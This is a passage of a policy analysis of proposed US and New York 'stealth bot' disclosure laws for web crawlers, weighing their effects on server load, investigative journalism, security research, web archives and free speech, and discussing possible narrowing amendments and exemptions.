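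Publishers seem to need disclosure to bill a bot's operator, but disclosure is far from enough to make the operator pay. The bill would help most if a publisher had exclusive articles and the FTC could enforce it against the AI company that had been taking them with disguised bots.

### Would servers have less to do?

EFF blames aggressive crawling rather than anonymity, and wants sites to use technical measures against harmful behaviour, whoever is responsible. Daly and Noble add that some overly aggressive crawlers are misconfigured, not malicious.

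Cloudflare's data supports part of this argument. Conroy estimates that more than half of the crawling by "good bots" refetches pages that haven't changed since the last visit. These bots already identify themselves, so a disclosure rule wouldn't remove any of those visits. Cloudflare is researching a way to signal to crawlers when there is nothing new to collect. The web has long had a simpler version, in which a bot asks the server to send a page only if it has changed since a given date. If it hasn't, the server sends a short reply instead.

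Sites can also limit how quickly each visitor can load pages, without knowing who is running a scraper or why. If a newspaper allowed ten pages a minute from each IP address, a scraper using one address would need almost 17 hours to collect 10,000 articles, which is slow enough not to strain the server.

Publishers reply that disguised operators get around such limits, which is true of operators who use residential proxies. If the same scraper spread its requests over 1,000 homes, each address would need to fetch only ten articles, and the scraper could finish in a minute without breaking the limit. The newspaper could cap total traffic instead, but then its readers would have to wait too.

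Rate limits therefore work well against careless bots but poorly against determined, well-funded ones, and EFF is too confident that technical measures can solve the problem. But the disclosure rule has the same weakness, because an operator willing to route its traffic through 1,000 home internet connections to avoid a rate limit is also unlikely to send its real name. The bill adds only the chance of a penalty for such an operator.

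Some engineers want to combine rate limits with anonymity. At an IETF meeting in November 2025, Eric Rescorla argued for protecting sites from bots that generate heavy traffic instead of trying to tell particular bots apart, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. Alissa Cooper suggested that a bot's identity is a poor guide to how it behaves. Daniel Gillmor warned that if bots kept disguising themselves and sites kept trying to detect them, signed requests might mainly give well-resourced companies easier access to sites.

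In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) have since proposed a system that would let sites admit wanted bots and limit their traffic without linking each request to a particular sender. The IETF group discussed it alongside Web Bot Auth in July 2026. The system would suit an operator that accepts a traffic limit but doesn't want every site to know its name. It can't stop an operator that skips the system and poses as a human reader.

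Disclosure could still reduce the load if operators began identifying their disguised bots and publishers blocked them. The load would return if the operators then hired disguised scrapers to fetch the same pages.

Congress could address the load directly by deleting "stealth" from the bill's burden rule, so that any bot that overwhelmed a site would break the law, even if it identified itself. That would expose every search engine to claims over ordinary crawling unless Congress also defined an excessive load. It could, for example, let each site publish a reasonable maximum crawl rate and penalise operators that repeatedly exceed it. Some bots in the Duke University test already followed such limits voluntarily.

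## Would it hinder journalists, researchers and archives?

Some people disguise bots to find out how a website treats its ordinary visitors. A reporter checking whether an airline quotes different customers different prices will learn little if every request gives the reporter's name and purpose. Civil society groups argue that under the stealth bot bills, such people could face penalties, or be blocked if they complied. The groups have a good case against the House bill's disguise rule, but some of their main examples are unrelated to New York's bill.

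### Who objects, and to which bill

In July 2026, EFF argued against New York's bill on the grounds that reporters, researchers and watchdog groups rely on unidentified bots, and that sites would block many of these bots if they gave their names. In August, EFF was among 18 civil society groups that asked Governor Hochul for a veto. The groups object to the duty to disclose and to subpoenas that publishers could get without showing any misconduct. (They also accuse the bill of "criminalizing" automated access, which is an exaggeration, since the penalties are civil.)

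The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps copies of old web pages, also supports the veto. It says aggressive scraping strains its own servers and Wikipedia's, and that a law covering only news sites would help neither. This objection doesn't apply to the House bill, which covers every kind of site.

Brown summarises two critics of the federal legislation. Re:Create, a coalition that campaigns on copyright, argued in July that mandatory identification would interfere with reporting on personalised prices and algorithmic discrimination. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology says bots were checking websites' security and accessibility, comparing prices and archiving pages long before AI companies wanted training data, and he sees the present dispute as part of a larger struggle over automated access. EFF's November article is about the Senate bill, while Bailey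 and Vartanian criticise the House and New York bills together.

Treating the bills together causes mistakes. Both EFF and the 18 groups cite investigations of Amazon as reasons to veto New York's bill, but that bill is very unlikely to apply to a crawler visiting Amazon's shop, because the shop would have to count as a news source. Bailey and Vartanian make the same error when they write that a journalist secretly investigating technology companies would break New York's law.

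A better example is a researcher who checks which advertising trackers newspapers load, or whether a newspaper charges readers in some neighbourhoods more for a subscription. New York's bill would require the researcher's bot to give the newspaper its operator's name and purpose. News publishers, who lobbied for the bill, would gain some protection from the kind of scrutiny their reporters apply to other companies.

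### Two investigations of Amazon

In summer 2016, reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, wrote a program that behaved like an Amazon customer in Brooklyn without a Prime subscription. The program collected the listings for 250 bestselling products over several weeks, as described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Shopping Algorithm*. The listings contained 6,973 offers from different sellers, according to ProPublica's *Amazon Pricing Data*.

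About 75% of the time, Amazon gave the most prominent position to its own offer or to one from a company that paid for its services, even when much cheaper offers were available, Money reported. This was partly because Amazon displayed its own products and those of its paying sellers without shipping costs, which customers who didn't qualify for free delivery discovered only at checkout. Amazon disputed the report, saying it rested on assumptions, according to GeekWire.

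The Markup, another non-profit newsroom, studied Amazon's search results five years later. It made its crawlers identify as ordinary Firefox browsers so that its reporters would see the same results as shoppers. *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021) reports that Amazon placed its own brands, and products sold only on Amazon, ahead of competitors with higher ratings and more reviews. In seven out of ten cases, knowing only whether a product belonged to either group was enough to predict whether Amazon would put it first.

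To test this, the reporters built a statistical model that predicted the top result from facts about each product. It was least accurate when they left out whether the product was an Amazon brand or exclusive, and star ratings and review counts mattered far less. The Markup acknowledges that it couldn't measure some factors, including price and bestseller rank, so the model doesn't prove how Amazon's software works. In response to the findings, members of the House Judiciary Committee wrote that Amazon's representatives "may have lied to Congress", and the committee asked the Justice Department to investigate, according to The Markup (2022).

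Supporters of the House bill would answer that it leaves such work legal. An op-ed in the San Saba News points out that the bill "doesn't ban bots outright", and Danielle Coffey told MediaPost that publishers want only "the most basic transparency disclosure". That answer is reasonable for a search engine, whose results don't depend on hiding its crawler from websites. But if The Markup had disclosed its crawler, Amazon could have blocked it or shown it different results.

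There is no evidence that Amazon would have changed its results, but being refused access is a realistic worry. Amazon's robots.txt already bars several AI bots that identify themselves. EFF also describes how Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who had used automated tools to study misinformation on Facebook, and demanded that they take down published work.

Researchers can sometimes manage without a disguised crawler. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the results of their own searches without running extra ones. Amazon's brands ranked higher than similar products, which supports The Markup's main finding, and their advantage was 30% to 60% as large as a sponsored product's. But with this method, a newsroom would have to recruit volunteers and wait for them to shop, and it couldn't easily run the same search from 20 cities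 on the same morning.

Other examples show that scraping is useful, but not that it has to be anonymous. Bailey and Vartanian cite a 2022 Wall Street Journal investigation that analysed more than 31,000 financial disclosures from about 12,000 senior federal employees. A crawler that identified itself as the Journal's could have collected the same forms unless a site blocked it, because the officials had already filed them. The same is probably true of disability advocates' scans of a million websites for accessibility problems.

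News Corp, which owns the Journal, supports the House bill. In a release from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026), its chief executive, Robert Thomson, praises the bill for "unmasking these bad boy bots" and says it would protect journalists. Several other backers also employ investigative reporters. They may think the bill wouldn't stop such work, or that AI scraping harms them more than losing a few investigations would.

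### The Markup's crawler under the House bill

The Markup's crawler would be a stealth bot under the draft bill because it gave a browser's name instead of its own and didn't disclose its purpose. The draft has no exception for journalism, research, security testing or archiving.

That alone wouldn't make The Markup liable, because the burden rule also requires likely harm. The reporters collected thousands of search results, a negligible load for a company of Amazon's size. Amazon could instead claim a commercial burden, since automated searches slightly distort its data on what shoppers want and may add false views to the ads beside the results. That claim would be very weak at this volume.

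The investigation did Amazon far more harm by prompting questions from Congress. But that harm came from what The Markup published, and the burden rule covers how a bot accesses a site, so a court should reject the claim. TollBit's broader reading of "commercial", which the bill's supporters prefer, would be more dangerous for reporters. It counts a publisher's lost sales as a commercial burden even though they happen after the copying, so Amazon could argue that damage from a critical article counts too.

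A smaller site, such as a local letting agency's, might well slow down if a reporter testing the agency for discrimination sent it 20,000 disguised requests in one night. The reporter could avoid most of that risk by spreading the requests over several weeks.

The disguise rule wouldn't apply to The Markup, although the reporters deliberately made the crawler look like a shopper's browser. Their statistical model might count as AI under the bill, whose definition includes systems that make predictions, but it wasn't generative AI, because it predicted a product's position and didn't produce text, images or other content.

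### If the reporter uses a language model

A newsroom repeating the investigation in 2026 might well use a language model, for instance to tell from a product page whether Amazon owns the brand. The disguise rule would then probably apply, because the reporter would be intentionally hiding the bot's nature to make it look human, and the bot would be collecting pages for use with a generative model. It wouldn't matter that Amazon suffered no harm.

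The result depends on what the model does:

| How the newsroom uses AI | Disguise rule |
|---|---|
| A statistical model predicts the top result | No violation |
| A language model writes the crawler's code but never sees the pages | Probably no violation |
| A language model sorts the pages, as planned from the start | Probably a violation |
| The reporter decides to use a language model only after collecting the pages | Probably no violation |
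| An AI agent runs the searches while posing as a shopper | Violation |

It is hard to see why the law should treat these reporters differently. In the first four cases, Amazon receives the same searches under the same Firefox name, and the newsroom doesn't compete with Amazon or resell its content.

If a court counted each of 3,000 searches as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $159 million. A judge is unlikely to order anything close to that, but a newsroom's lawyer would have to mention it before the reporting began. Bailey and Vartanian argue that researchers who can't tell what the bill forbids may give up scraping.

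Non-profit newsrooms would face less risk from the FTC than for-profit newspapers, because the FTC's powers generally don't extend to non-profits. A state attorney general could still sue The Markup or ProPublica, though the bill doesn't clearly let states collect civil penalties. An official who disliked an article might also demand a newsroom's records without filing a case, and the bill expressly leaves the states' investigative powers in place.

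Coffey has said that publishers need enforcement against "bad actors", and nothing suggests that the sponsors want to punish reporters. The FTC has also brought few cases under the ticket bot law, which makes a test case against a newspaper unlikely. But reporters would have to rely on officials' restraint, because the disguise rule doesn't distinguish between a newsroom and a company that steals articles.

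### Security research

Security researchers often need to look like potential victims. A criminal running a fake bank login page may show it only to visitors who seem to be ordinary customers and send known security scanners to a blank page. A scanner that disclosed its name and purpose would miss the fraud. EFF gives a similar reason for crawling sites anonymously to identify trackers for Privacy Badger, its privacy tool.

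Under the House bill, a scanner that quietly loads a few pages would rarely burden a legitimate site. A test for weaknesses is riskier because it deliberately sends unusual requests, which can crash badly built software. If the site's owner ordered the test, the researcher can easily disclose it. Bailey and Vartanian mention the federal government's free scanning for organisations, but an organisation that signs up already knows who is scanning it.

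The disguise rule creates a larger problem. A security company might use a bot that poses as a customer to collect web pages, then use a language model to judge whether they are scams. That bot appears to violate the rule even if it visits only criminals' sites. The FTC wouldn't sue on a scammer's behalf, but large companies usually want to comply with the law even when they don't expect it to be enforced.

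NetChoice's complaint about cybersecurity scanning concerns New York's bill, which would have a narrower effect because it covers only visits to news sites. The bill could still affect a company that checks newspapers' advertisements for malicious code, because attackers can hide the code from visitors they recognise as scanners.

### Web archives

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has saved more than a trillion web pages. Reporters use it to find statements that governments and companies have deleted, and lawyers use its copies as evidence in court. The Archive is large and well known, so it loses little secrecy by giving its name, but it is concerned about how websites will use that information.

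It fears that they would block archivists or retaliate in other ways. Publishers might understandably block the Archive, since an AI company that can't crawl a newspaper may find the same articles there. But this would also harm the public record of local news. Techdirt complains that some long-time advocates of an open internet now welcome restrictions on access because they expect the restrictions to hurt AI companies. Sites can already legally block the Archive, and neither bill would change that, but both would make it harder for archivists to get around a block by using an undeclared crawler. Publishers would probably reply that an archivist has no more right than an AI company to ignore a refusal.

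Archives would also have trouble stating a purpose. An archive saves a page because someone may need it in 30 years, for reasons nobody can predict. "Preservation and public access" might be enough for the House bill, but New York's bill would require a list of every possible use, which an archive can't honestly provide.

Some small archiving projects would probably be safe under both of the bill's prohibitions, even if they use stealth bots. Suppose a volunteer runs a short script to save a town council's web pages before a redesign, and the script sends only the default name of its programming library. That makes it a stealth bot under the House bill, but a few hundred page loads wouldn't burden the council's site, and the script doesn't pretend to be a person.

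### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and critics use it against disclosure rules in three ways.

Bailey and Vartanian rely on the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court thought people would be afraid to ask. Bailey and Vartanian argue that making readers of public web pages identify themselves has the same effect.

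The government would probably answer that under the postal law, the government itself held the mail and learned who wanted it. The stealth bot bills would send a bot's name to a private website, and anyone could still read the page anonymously by hand. The comparison with the postal law is stronger for a study of 100,000 pages, which nobody can do by hand.

The second argument concerns compelled speech. EFF (2018), in a letter to a California senator about an earlier bot law, cited *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court rejected a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached the charity. The Court reasoned that forcing people to say something they otherwise wouldn't changes the content of their speech. But the Court also accepted that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were paid professionals.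 By analogy, Congress might be able to require a bot to identify itself as a bot, but find it harder to make a reporter explain an investigation to its target.

Courts are also more tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose plain facts in their advertising. The government could argue that a user-agent string is an equally plain fact, visible only to the site's operator. That argument would work better against a commercial scraper than against a newsroom, which isn't advertising anything when it collects data.

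Thirdly, the Supreme Court has protected anonymous speech in cases such as *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), which concerned unsigned leaflets. The government could reply that a crawler reads and doesn't speak, but gathering information is often a step towards publishing it. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a federal judge in Washington let researchers continue a First Amendment challenge to the federal hacking law. They wanted to create fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination.

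Lamo and Calo (2019) write in *Regulating Bot Speech* that requiring bots to disclose that they are bots seems at first to raise few free speech concerns, because it neither censors anyone nor reveals who is speaking. The laws they discuss would require bots only to indicate that they aren't human. The stealth bot bills would also require bots to disclose their purpose, and New York's would require the company's name too.

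If a court decided that the First Amendment applied, it would probably apply at least intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government would have to show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, that it doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary, and that people have other good ways to communicate. Protecting servers and preventing deception would very likely count as important interests.

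The burden rule should do fairly well on this test because it requires likely harm, although critics could call the word "burden" too vague. The disguise rule is more vulnerable because it would penalise a harmless investigation for the software the reporter used to read the results, and Congress could protect publishers from AI scrapers without doing that. A court could refuse to apply the rule to journalism while leaving it in force against commercial scrapers. New York's duty to list every possible use is also hard to defend as necessary, particularly because publishers would learn little from a long generic list.

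### How California narrowed its bot law

In California, Senator Robert Hertzberg's bill SB 1001 drew some of the same objections in 2018. The bill was a response to bots that posed as people on social media, including the Russian accounts active before the 2016 election. EFF said at the time that an early version would have made it illegal to use a bot to communicate with people online without disclosing that it wasn't a person. Social media platforms would have had 72 hours to investigate each reported bot and, if necessary, label or remove it.

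EFF opposed that version in its May 2018 letter. It argued that the bill would catch poetry, political speech and satire along with fraud, and that the state might find it hard to enforce without unmasking the anonymous people behind the bots. EFF then worked with Hertzberg's office on amendments. The final law differs in four main ways, according to EFF and an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that largely repeats EFF's case:

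- It applies only to bots that someone uses to influence a sale or a vote.
- The user must intend to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the message.
- An account counts as a bot only if a person isn't behind all or substantially all of its activity, so a scheduled post doesn't qualify.
- It covers only platforms with at least ten million US visitors a month, and it doesn't require them to take accounts down.

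The law took effect on 1 July 2019. EFF, a former opponent, called the changes a "crucial victory", but its approval doesn't establish that the law is constitutional. The Knight essay also concedes that the law probably won't stop foreign operators who don't care whether they break it, a weakness the House bill shares.

California's legislators narrowed their bill to the purposes that worried them, deceptive selling and campaigning. Congress could also narrow the House bill by purpose. It couldn't simply copy California's text, because that dealt with bots that talk to people, and the House bill mostly deals with bots that read websites. The House bill's disguise rule requires an intent to look human but no further harmful purpose. An equivalent amendment would limit the rule to people who disguise a bot to train a commercial AI model or supply it with other people's content.

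### Possible exemptions

Congress would have to write any exemptions into the bill itself, because the draft doesn't let the FTC issue regulations. The DMCA's ban on bypassing access controls is more flexible. It has exceptions for security testing, among other things, and the Librarian of Congress can grant new temporary exceptions every three years.

Congress could exempt journalism, academic research, security testing and archiving by name, but an AI company could exploit that by calling its data collection research or by paying a non-profit to collect the data. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes huge copies of the web, has supplied training text to many AI developers, though it doesn't aim to serve any one of them. Congress could close part of this loophole by withdrawing the exemption from anyone who passes the content to a commercial AI developer. But that would hinder archives,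 which exist to make their copies available to everyone.

An exemption for recognised news organisations and universities would be harder to abuse. But it would leave out freelancers, volunteers and most independent security researchers, and let officials decide who counts as a journalist.

Congress could instead exempt anyone who makes only a few requests. If the limit were 500 a day for each site, The Markup could easily have worked within it, but so could the scraping firm in the earlier example, which copies 10,000 articles in 30 days, or about 333 a day. A limit based on volume protects servers, but it would exempt slow theft of content as well as journalistic investigations.

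Researchers could also be allowed to register their bots with a trusted body and visit sites under a browser's name. If a site complained about a particular visit, the body would check whether a registered project was responsible. Researchers could still visit without warning, but someone could be held accountable. If the government kept the register, however, it would have a list of ongoing investigations, including those into the government itself, and the comparison with *Lamont* would be much stronger. A university consortium or press association might be safer, if websites trusted it.

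Narrowing the disguise rule along California's lines would probably solve more problems than any of these exemptions. It would protect the reporter who sorts search results with a language model and the security company that uses one to recognise scams, without requiring either to prove professional status. The main loophole would be that resellers could say they didn't know their customers were building AI products. Congress could cover resellers who had reason to know, which would at least catch firms that advertise their data for AI training.

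Congress could narrow the burden rule by requiring a "substantial" burden and excluding harm from publishing accurate findings. Publishers would have little reason to object to the first change, since a scraper that does serious damage would still be liable. They might resist the second if worded too loosely, because an AI company could argue that a chatbot's summary of a newspaper article also counts as accurate findings.
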